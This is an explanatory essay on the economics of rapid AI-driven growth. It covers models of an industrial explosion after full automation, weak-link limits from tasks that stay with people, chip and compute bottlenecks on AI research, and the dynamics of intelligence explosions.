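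If buildings had an average wait of two years and equipment half a year, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, without accounting for costlier mining. Using a separate lag for each industry, as Binder does in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, changes the result very little. But those lags assume that AI eliminates all the time now spent on permits and other regulation. That would require governments to agree, which automation doesn't guarantee.

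### Building an economy that can grow this fast

These rates all apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The present US economy does not have that mix, because it makes far too few capital goods.

| Sector | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
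| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

These six sectors now make up about a tenth of output and would make up more than three fifths. Robots would account for only 1.4 percent and data centres for 0.5 percent. Binder warns against taking these shares too literally, because prices would change a great deal.

The example with two industries shows why the change takes time. Suppose again that only 32 of the 160 machines make machines, and ignore what consumers need. The quickest way to grow is to put every new machine into machine-making. That industry then grows at a rate of 1 a year, and after 1.9 years it has 213 machines and can use all the materials the economy produces. It makes sense to expand the materials industry only after that point, and its output doubles after another 1.1 years. So the first doubling of materials takes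 three years, while the next takes only 1.1.

Binder also has a simple formula for the length of the transition. Suppose investors put a share i of today's output Y into a new automated sector each year, and this sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital K grows according to

yearly change in K = gK + iY

Starting from nothing, it reaches this size after t years:

K = (iY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

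The economy's total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy, which we can treat as constant. If capital is worth v years of output, the new sector then needs capital of vY. Putting vY in place of K and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/i)

For example, suppose g is 0.5 and v is 2. About 13 percent of US GDP goes into structures, equipment and housing, which Binder takes as a rough upper limit on i. At that limit, gv/i is 7.7, the logarithm of 8.7 is 2.16, and the economy doubles in 4.3 years. If investors put in only 1 percent of output, doubling takes 9.2 years. Cutting investment thirteenfold only slightly more than doubles the doubling time, because the new sector soon funds most of its own growth.

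The formula treats all output as one product. Binder's fuller model of the transition has 71 sectors, each limited by the capacity it has already built, and holds consumption and foreign trade at their present levels. He uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry needs energy. The table gives the years from full automation, excluding construction lags.

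| Scenario | Energy output doubles | Reaches 4 times | Reaches 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current plant use | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing, current plant use | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing, emergency plant use | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Energy doubles more slowly because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. After the first doubling, the economy has mostly reached the mix of industries that grows fastest, and the second doubling takes less than two years.

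If buildings take half a year to construct and equipment takes about five weeks, the first doubling at emergency use would take about 4 years instead of 2.4. Energy output would grow by an average of 19 percent a year over that period, well below the usual threshold for explosive growth of 30 percent a year and even further below the rates in the main results.

Dismantling existing buildings and machines for their parts would save a few months at most, because people still need most of what this capital produces, and much of the remaining capital is housing.

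### How much the result depends on the assumptions

These calculations start from the point when robots and AI can do every job in production. Binder doesn't estimate when that will be. His transition model also leaves out the time investors and builders would need to learn to use the new technology. But companies would probably have automated a good deal and built many more chip and robot factories before full automation, which would give the economy a better start than it has now.

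Full automation has to include construction, mining, manufacturing and power, but not doctors or babysitters, since the fastest-growing economy needs neither. Binder argues that a few remaining tasks would matter less than people expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This is true only if those workers can learn the task and are willing to change jobs. A 20-fold expansion also takes just over four doublings, or about five years at a doubling time of 1.2 years, so a task that stayed hard to automate would limit growth fairly soon.

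In the 71-sector model, a single planner chooses every investment, which makes the transition look easier than it would be. Real companies would have to guess what others would build, and some would build the wrong things. Having a single planner is also one reason investment in Epoch AI's GATE model is implausibly high.

Binder replies that the planner's particular goal hardly matters. Economists have proved a "turnpike theorem", which implies that someone who wants as many shoes as possible in the distant future should first build the fastest-growing economy, then switch to making shoes near the end. The name compares this to taking a fast toll road for most of a long trip. But the theorem describes the best plan, which investors with less foresight or patience might not follow.

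Binder treats the United States as if it made everything it uses. A single country could grow faster by importing machinery during the transition, when it is short of capital goods, or more slowly if foreign suppliers of essential parts couldn't keep up. The assumption is correct for the world as a whole, but many countries would start with less industry than the United States, and Binder found no reliable data for China.

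The estimate is probably too low because it assumes today's production methods. American companies chose those methods when labour was expensive, and Binder later found that other known methods could raise the maximum rate to between 1 and 2 a year. The input-output table also fixes the proportions of inputs, so the estimate leaves out responses to scarcity, such as using aluminium instead of copper.

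Sector averages can also hide shortages, for example if one specialised part takes years longer to produce than other parts. The model groups millions of products into only 398 sectors, and it treats every dollar of machinery as equally easy to expand.

### Would the economy run out of chips first?

Computer chips are the most disputed example. When Binder published his estimates on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle to growth. The reader doubted that extra spending could overcome the extreme complexity and long lead times of chipmaking.

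Binder, who comments there as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even if they are expensive, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by producing more. He admitted that he hadn't examined the question in detail, and that a chip shortage might be hidden inside one of his larger sectors.

His argument works best once the economy is growing steadily. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, demand rises 3.3-fold in the two years it takes to build a chip factory, so builders would have to start 3.3 times as much capacity as they would if factories could be built instantly. The economy could afford this because chips are such a small part of it. At the beginning of the transition, however, the first new factories can't produce chips until they are finished, no matter how much is spent. Chips' small share of total cost doesn't rule out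 a bottleneck, because a shortage in a low-cost industry can still hold up every other industry that depends on it.

Another participant suggested making more chips with older designs, since the machines that print the most advanced circuits are especially hard to produce in quantity. Such chips would do less work for the same electricity, so they would add to the demand for power.

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people will limit how far manufacturing can expand by 2034, although a significant expansion still looks plausible. Binder's scenario begins after AI has removed this shortage. Until then, the shortage could slow the supply of chips and so delay full automation.

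### Do forecasts of slow growth rule out full automation?

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues that they are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He writes that this may be right, but that it is "a claim about technology rather than economics."

His calculations support much of this. If machines could do all the work of producing machines, buildings and energy at anything like the costs he assumes, the economy could physically grow many times faster than it does now. Even if robots and computing cost ten times his central estimate and factories ran no more hours than today, it could double in 2.1 years. These figures would have to be badly wrong for physical limits alone to hold such an economy to 3 percent growth.

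But an economist can forecast slow growth without ruling out full automation. Full automation might come after the forecast period, or so late in it that the economy is still building machine tools and power plants when the period ends. Governments might also restrict the new factories. Binder expects regulation to cause delays but thinks some country would always be tempted to allow the factories. Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

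The two sides also forecast different quantities, usually GDP for economists and physical output for Binder. He doesn't try to convert his forecast into GDP, because he expects manufactured goods to become extremely cheap once machines make everything. The supply of steel and machinery could double in a year while GDP, which also includes haircuts and childcare, grew much more slowly.

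## The case that tasks left to people keep growth slow

Binder's growth rates apply only once machines can do every job in production. Many economists expect people to keep some of those jobs for decades, and they argue that growth will stay fairly slow until machines do nearly all of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts a version of this idea named after the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger, rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and leaked, causing the whole shuttle to explode. In an automated economy, the weak links would be the tasks that people still do at their old speed while machines do everything else.

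### The arithmetic of weak links

Suppose an economy needs many equally important tasks, and people do all of them at first. Machines then take over a share f of the tasks and do them in unlimited quantities for free. If the people on the other tasks carry on as before, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1−f))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is one, so output doubles when machines do half of the tasks and rises tenfold when they do 90 percent.

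People displaced by machines can also move to the remaining tasks. If they do those tasks as well as the people already there, each remaining task gets 1/(1−f) times as many workers, and output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−f). With σ at 0.5, output quadruples in total when machines do half of the tasks and rises 100-fold when they do 90 percent.

| Tasks that machines do | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
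|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, nobody moves | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 50%, workers move | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90%, nobody moves | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 90%, workers move | 18 | 27 | 100 |
| 99%, nobody moves | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 |
| 99%, workers move | 316 | 720 | 10,000 |

The last few tasks to be automated matter as much as all the earlier ones. With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move between tasks, automating the first 90 percent of tasks raises output 100-fold, and automating the next 9 percent raises it another 100-fold. If automation stops at 90 percent, even infinitely good machines can't raise output more than 100-fold.

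When σ is low, the result depends more on whether workers can move to other tasks than on anything else in the table. Some widely quoted estimates leave this out. Jones and Tonetti estimate the effect of AI doing all cognitive work in unlimited quantities, assuming that this work accounts for half of labour income and so a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output rises by just under a fifth, but this assumes that the displaced workers produce nothing afterwards. If they could do the remaining human work as well as the people already doing it, output would rise by 48 percent. If investment then doubled the capital used in the other tasks, output would be 2.4 times its starting level.

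In a similar estimate from Charles Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, GDP rises by 19 percent if AI replaces half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2 and no workers move to other tasks. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 0.9 percent if σ is 0.3. The earlier example of free computing gave a larger gain, 4.1 percent, because the resources once spent on computing moved to other uses.

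### How large is σ?

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The closest evidence comes from studies of substitution between capital and labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite three: a review of many earlier estimates, which average 0.3, and two recent studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ. When wages rise, firms can use more of the products of machine tasks and less of those of human tasks, or they can give some of the human tasks to machines. σ measures only the first response. The figures reflect both, so substitution between tasks alone should be harder than they imply. Jones and Tonetti therefore use 0.3, half the value in Epoch AI's GATE model.

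Proponents of this view also cite the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. An elasticity of substitution (σ) below one would produce a fall like this. But if σ were 0.3 and computers did a fixed list of tasks, a tenfold drop in the cost of computing would cut their share of income by about 80 percent, whereas it has fallen only 30 percent since its peak. Either computers kept taking over new tasks or σ is well above 0.3, and we can't tell which from the income share alone.

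There is fairly good evidence that σ is below one, but poor evidence on how far below. All of this evidence comes from modest changes in costs. The models assume that σ would stay the same if some tasks became thousands of times cheaper, which nobody has been able to test.

### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use a model with weak links to work out how much past growth came from automation. In their model, either a person or a machine can do any task, and the productivity of each varies by task and over time. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person.

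At the moment of the switch, the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards. Suppose a job costs $100 with either, and the machine improves by 4 percent a year while the worker doesn't improve at all. After 18 years the machine does the job for $49. For the whole economy, this gives

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

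The baseline covers people getting better at their own tasks and anything else that affects productivity, such as higher quality. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was no higher than −0.1 percent a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. On these figures, all of the productivity growth came from machines improving faster than people.

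To get these estimates, they needed the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, and called this step a "heroic measurement". They asked it to list essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed throughout the period, then asked how far firms had automated each task at different dates. On average, its answers put the share done by machines at a third in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. The rate was slightly lower in retail and above 4 percent in computer manufacturing.

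They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

With these figures, Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks after 1950. Machines would still have improved, but their products would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvements in machines would then have hardly affected total output. Annual productivity growth would have been about 1 percentage point lower, a loss of 87 percent. In industries where the data start in 1987, stopping new automation that year would have removed half of productivity growth in retail and software, 57 percent in car manufacturing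 and 20 percent in computers.

The 87 percent figure is uncertain. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1. If the true rate of automation was half what the AI tool reported, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the upper limit on the baseline rises to 1.1 percent. Nearly all productivity growth could then have come from people getting better at their own work and from the other sources in the baseline. Jones and Tonetti called the tool the key "weak link" in their results in their January 2026 draft, and they plan to repeat the queries many times to check their consistency. That draft put the lead of machines at 5 percentage points or more in every industry, but by March the minimum had fallen to about 3.

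### Two projections

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. This raises output, which pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti set β at 3 and σ at 0.3, and assume that people get better at their own tasks by half a percent a year.

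In the first projection, AI continues the pattern of the past and machines improve as fast as they have in US business overall. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent in 2075. By 2060, average income is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

In the second projection, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks can only ever be done by people. Jones and Tonetti have kept revising the numbers. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the fast projection reaches 13 percent, while the slow projection hardly changes.

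In both projections, growth in the distant future depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, the economy becomes an AK economy with ever-better machines, and growth explodes. If people always keep 3 percent of the tasks, growth eventually drops to half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slow projection, these paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we couldn't tell from decades of growth data which one we were on.

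Jones and Tonetti call the explosion notably slow even in the fast projection, because it takes about 40 years. That is slow compared with the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues, but growth near 10 percent in 2040 would be faster than the United States has ever sustained. The slow projection assumes that AI won't change the pace of automation much, which is the main point in dispute.

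Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of the model but disputes the dates. It forecasts that robots will match people at general labour around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that the value of σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are things like energy instead of human labour. That is right within the model, but the early date also depends on the post's expectation that physical work will follow the pattern of computer work, where AI systems have been completing longer and longer tasks.

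### Why Jones expects decades and not years

Jones thinks that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but that weak links will delay the large gains. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as the computers people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide which matrix to invert, for example, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

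Jones also points out that electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived without changing the long-run US growth rate. He suggests in his slides that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the latest of them. This record is good evidence that one major invention doesn't automatically raise the growth rate, but it is weaker evidence about machines that could do every human task, because none of the earlier inventions came close to that.

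In the slides, Jones says growth could explode, "but slowly". He gives driverless cars as an example of a long delay, because a well-known race for them took place more than 20 years ago, in 2005. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. The blog Conversable Economist concludes from his essay that the effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two, but the fast projection doesn't support so definite a conclusion.

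Jones adds that, because of weak links, the dangers of AI may arrive sooner than its benefits. Most links have to improve before output rises much, but someone could do great damage by using AI to break a single link, for example by hacking the financial system.

Jones set out his argument about weak links before he went on leave from Stanford in mid-2026 to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic. He also co-leads a group advising the US central bank on productivity and jobs, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, an announcement by SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford.

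### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas make a broader case about the next 10 to 15 years. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, and they stress that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10 percent. A textbook model with harmless-looking numbers can easily produce an explosion. Their objection is that such models quietly assume five things, all of which would have to be true:

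1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI doesn't lead to cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in this period, so their baseline is 4 to 5 percent. They add that Anthropic's economic model shows double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. They have also bet money on a related claim.

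The second assumption restates the weak-link argument in terms of spending. GDP growth is the average growth in output across products, weighted by spending on each. Suppose half of all spending goes to automated products whose output grows by 30 percent a year, and the output of everything else grows by 2 percent. GDP grows by 16 percent at first. With an elasticity of 0.5 between the two groups, automated products become cheap so quickly that their share of spending falls to 20 percent after five years and 6 percent after ten. GDP growth falls to 7.5 percent and then to 3.6 percent, even though the output of automated products still grows by 30 percent a year. To keep GDP growing by 16 percent, machines would have to keep taking over the production of more of the other products.

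Moll and Imas say that other half could still include messy jobs, goods whose value lies in a relationship between people, and scarce physical inputs. The third assumption, about saving and demand, raises separate questions.

The five assumptions may not all be necessary. In an AK economy, growth can exceed 10 percent with no improvement in technology, so the fifth assumption matters much less if automation is broad and people invest heavily. Cyber incidents would have to destroy several percent of output every year to turn double-digit growth into single-digit growth.

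A list like this can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. Five independent assumptions with a 70 percent chance each would all hold only 17 percent of the time, but these assumptions are connected. An AI that could automate most jobs within ten years could probably automate a lot of research too, and high profits from automation would encourage firms to invest. Moll and Imas's strongest point is about the first two assumptions, because double-digit GDP growth requires automation that is both fast and very broad.

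### Work that may stay with people

Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people might still do in several decades: looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Several of these require dexterity and good vision in surroundings that vary each time. Human movement and vision evolved over millions of years, which may be why they are hard to automate. Even if a robot could do such a job, it might cost more than the worker.

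If 5 percent of tasks stayed with people permanently, unlimited automation of the rest would raise output 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. If all the displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks, output would rise 72-fold. After that, growth would depend on how fast people got better at those tasks.

These tasks differ in how much they would hold back physical expansion. An economy without robot electricians couldn't build factories faster than human electricians could wire them. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would limit GDP but not the output of steel and robots. Bayesian Investor makes a similar distinction and expects that industrial expansion won't need any of the tasks people keep.

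### The race between automation and weak links

Weak links don't hold growth down if machines take them over fast enough. In the task model, when workers can move and investment keeps machines plentiful,

growth of output per worker = people's improvement + x / (1−σ)

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3 and x at its historical 1.7 percent, automation contributes 2.4 percent a year. To contribute 10 percent, machines would have to take over 7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and to contribute 30 percent, they would have to take over 21 percent. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent corresponds to an x of about 3 percent, or nearly twice the historical rate.

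Raising the share of tasks that are automated from today's 81 percent to 99 percent would increase output per worker 67-fold at this value of σ, however long it took, but the growth rate would be higher if it took fewer years.

| Years to go from 81% to 99% | Average contribution to growth per year |
|---|---|
| 15 | 28% |
| 40 | 11% |
| 100 | 4.2% |
| 173 (the historical rate) | 2.4% |

Much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists is about which row of this table is right. The figures also assume that the economy can build the necessary machines in time, an assumption that is least plausible for the first row.

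Automation could speed itself up by improving technology, which is how growth can reach a singularity despite weak links in the model by Davidson and colleagues. A version with a single technology shows how fast automation has to advance. Suppose each 1 percent improvement in technology lets machines take over η percent of the remaining human tasks. The improvement then raises output by η/(1−σ) percent. If research receives a fixed share of output, research effort rises by the same percentage. Ideas get harder to find at the rate β, so growth keeps accelerating when

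η / (1−σ) > β

With σ at 0.5 and the economy-wide β of 3, each doubling of technology has to remove at least 65 percent of the tasks that people still do. For software research alone, where β is about 1, the same formula gives only 29 percent of the human research tasks. This calculation leaves out other research bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments.

The condition also explains the gap between Jones and Tonetti's two projections. In the slow one, ideas initially improve by about 1 percent a year and machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks, so η is 1.7. Dividing by 1 − σ, which is 0.7, gives 2.4, and adding 0.5 for people's own improvement gives 2.9, just short of the 3 needed for an explosion. In the fast projection, the total is about 6. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in the slow projection would increase its total to 3.9 if nothing else changed.

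By Jones and Tonetti's numbers, the US economy is already close to the point where automation would be fast enough to keep weak links from preventing explosive growth. Even in the fast projection, though, the acceleration takes about 40 years. It also requires η to stay high enough until the last tasks are automated. If those tasks are much harder to automate than the earlier ones, η falls as the economy approaches them, and growth slows before it can explode.

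### What the task model leaves out

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers Jones and Tonetti's work a reasonable account of past automation but doubts it will persuade AI optimists. Nothing in the model is specific to AI, and most of the data predate recent progress in AI.

Coey proposes adding digital workers, a third kind of input alongside people and ordinary machines. Their number would grow with investment in AI:

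yearly change in digital workers = AI investment − depreciation

The main drag on growth in the model is that the number of people grows slowly, however much is invested. Digital workers could remove this drag, but adding them changes the forecast only if they can take over tasks that other machines can't, because machines in the existing model can already replace people completely at any task where machines are cheaper. The effect of taking over those extra tasks is the same as a jump in x. AI that learns many jobs at once could plausibly cause such a jump, and a model fitted to the gradual automation of the past would not predict it.

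Coey also suggests that research would concentrate on the bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. In reality, the remaining human tasks would take up a growing share of spending, so companies would have a growing incentive to automate them. This makes a long tail of unautomated tasks less likely, though the incentive doesn't guarantee that companies would succeed. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent self-improving AI that advances faster than other technology.

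Coey also points out that Jones and Tonetti assume either a person or a machine does each task, so a better machine never makes a worker better at a task the worker still does. Many people instead use AI as a tool within their own work. If people and machines do the bottleneck tasks together, better AI would raise output on those tasks without replacing anyone. In Jones and Tonetti's case of permanent weak links, growth eventually falls to half a percent a year because that is how fast people improve. If AI tools helped people improve by 3 percent a year on the tasks they kept, growth would settle at 3 percent instead.

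The historical estimates seem to be evidence against this, since Jones and Tonetti find almost no improvement in people's own productivity after 1950, despite the spread of computers. But that finding depends on the answers from the AI tool. If automation actually happened at half the estimated rate, people's own productivity could have grown by as much as 1 percent a year.

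## Can research speed up without more chips and experiments?

AI research may be limited by chips as well as by people. A researcher who thinks of a better way to train AI usually has to test it by training a model, which takes chips and time. AI could supply thousands of extra researchers, but they would all have to share the existing chips. If progress depends on the number of experiments, most of these researchers would spend their time waiting, and software could improve only as fast as factories supplied new chips. Manufacturing would then limit a takeoff that started in research.

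### Can researchers replace computing power?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and compute, the computing power for experiments. If σ is above one, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models. If σ is below one, extra researchers can make up for the shortage only up to a point, because ideas eventually need large tests.

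The table shows how much total research effort rises when a company adds researchers but no chips. It assumes computing starts at two thirds of research spending, the share Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI.

| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times the effort | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 169 | unlimited |

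In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what this means for a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above one, the condition for an explosion is the same as without a compute bottleneck. If σ is exactly one, the condition is harder to meet. With labour's share of spending at a third and no duplicated work, β has to be below a third instead of below one. If σ is below one, software progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

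### Two estimates with opposite answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies' response reveals how easily they could replace one with the other. The first equation is

log(compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

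This gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that when compute became 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not prevent a software explosion.

The second version allows for the growth of the largest models. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, what matters is the number of such experiments a company can run:

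near-frontier experiments = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x measures how well researchers can predict full-size results from smaller tests. If experiments a thousandth of the size are good enough, x is 1,000. When this measure replaces raw compute, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

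The two versions disagree because computing became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves but the largest model needs ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. This suggests that what they were buying is a good substitute if it had become cheaper, as in the first version, but that they couldn't manage without it if it had become more expensive, as in the second.

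The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which makes it very hard to learn how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

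The first estimate has problems too. Adjusting for the size of the largest models reversed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Using only data since 2020 lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, just below the dividing line. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

These observations also all come from a time when people did nearly all the research. AI might be better than people at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones. A single improvement would not change whether growth explodes, but if AI kept getting better at this, a fixed stock of chips could support more and more useful experiments.

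### From automated tasks to faster research

Research needs more than thinking and computing. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the task model to research in any field. In his model, the speed-up from AI depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are, which is determined by the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. He puts this elasticity at about 0.5 for the typical field, based on an earlier study of how members of research teams substitute for each other in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study is only indirect evidence about substitution between people and machines.

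Suppose people do half the tasks in a field and account for two thirds of its spending. The table shows how many times as fast research would go at first, on the same budget, if AI took over some of the human tasks and machines became more productive at all of theirs.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better than now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
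| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

The tasks still left to people used to take a tenth of two thirds of the budget, or one fifteenth. Everything else is now free, so the whole budget can go to those tasks, which is 15 times as much as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, research speeds up by the square of 15, or 225 times.

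AI speeds up research more by taking over more tasks than by doing a few tasks extremely well. Even infinitely good machines can't make research ten times as fast until AI has taken over about half of the human tasks.

The limits in the table also apply only if every machine improves, including microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI takes over 90 percent of the human tasks but can't improve half of the existing equipment, the limit falls from 225 to 18. Jones therefore expects large differences between fields. In software design and pure mathematics, where nearly all of the work is thinking, very capable AI could speed up progress enormously. New drugs, however, must be tested in cells, animals and people. If these tests take half of a field's budget and AI does everything else for free, research can go at most four times as fast.

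Even four times may be too high, because the model includes the cost of tests but not the time they take. Adding researchers doesn't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years. Chip research has a similar delay, since engineers can't be sure that a new manufacturing process works until they have built the equipment and made chips with it. This delay matters for the whole economy because chip research has the largest effect in the calculations by Davidson and colleagues.

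AI research is somewhere between software design and drug development, since its experiments run on computers but are expensive. If experiments take two thirds of the budget and AI does the rest for free, the same formula gives a speed-up of 2.25. This assumes the company can spend the money it saves on more chips. If it can't buy more, the speed-up is only 1.5.

### The time each round takes

Experiments also limit how quickly one improvement can follow another. Someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help to build the next one, although most models of a software explosion treat progress as continuous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed to produce each new system the "generation time", and proves that growth can reach a singularity only if this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however productive each generation becomes.

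The paper illustrates this with a calculation that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, which doubles their own speed. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, every doubling after the fifth takes a month. Computers still become about 4,000 times as fast every year, but this growth is exponential and never reaches a singularity.

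How short a round can get depends on what AI is improving. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and developing a better training method could take months, while AI can rewrite some of the software tools around a model in seconds. The fastest loops will probably run out of improvements soon unless the model itself is changed. The paper therefore expects rounds to reach a minimum length and considers a period of fast exponential growth quite plausible. Such growth could still be dangerous, because even if research sped up tenfold and then accelerated no further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

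### More kinds of task or more work per chip

AI can contribute more to research by learning new kinds of task (capability) or by getting more done with each chip (efficiency). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows that neither can sustain acceleration by itself while chips and human staff are fixed. The tasks left to people hold research back if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more tasks if only capability improves.

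Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and its chips can run AI that does the work of another 9,000. While AI can do only half of the tasks, the people doing the other half are a bottleneck. Once AI can do 90 percent, the company can fully use its people and chips, and its research capacity equals that of 10,000 people. Extending AI to the last 10 percent of tasks adds nothing, because the company has no spare chips to run it on. Capacity can rise further only with more efficient software or more chips. If capacity stays at 10,000, progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

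The paper counts better work on a task AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, so its result doesn't mean greater intelligence is useless. An AI that got better at choosing experiments would add to research capacity without extra chips.

To test whether both kinds of progress are fast enough, the paper compares each with the growth of research staff, which it puts at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year. Efficiency grew at 0.92 a year. Dividing that by the staff growth rate gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of one.

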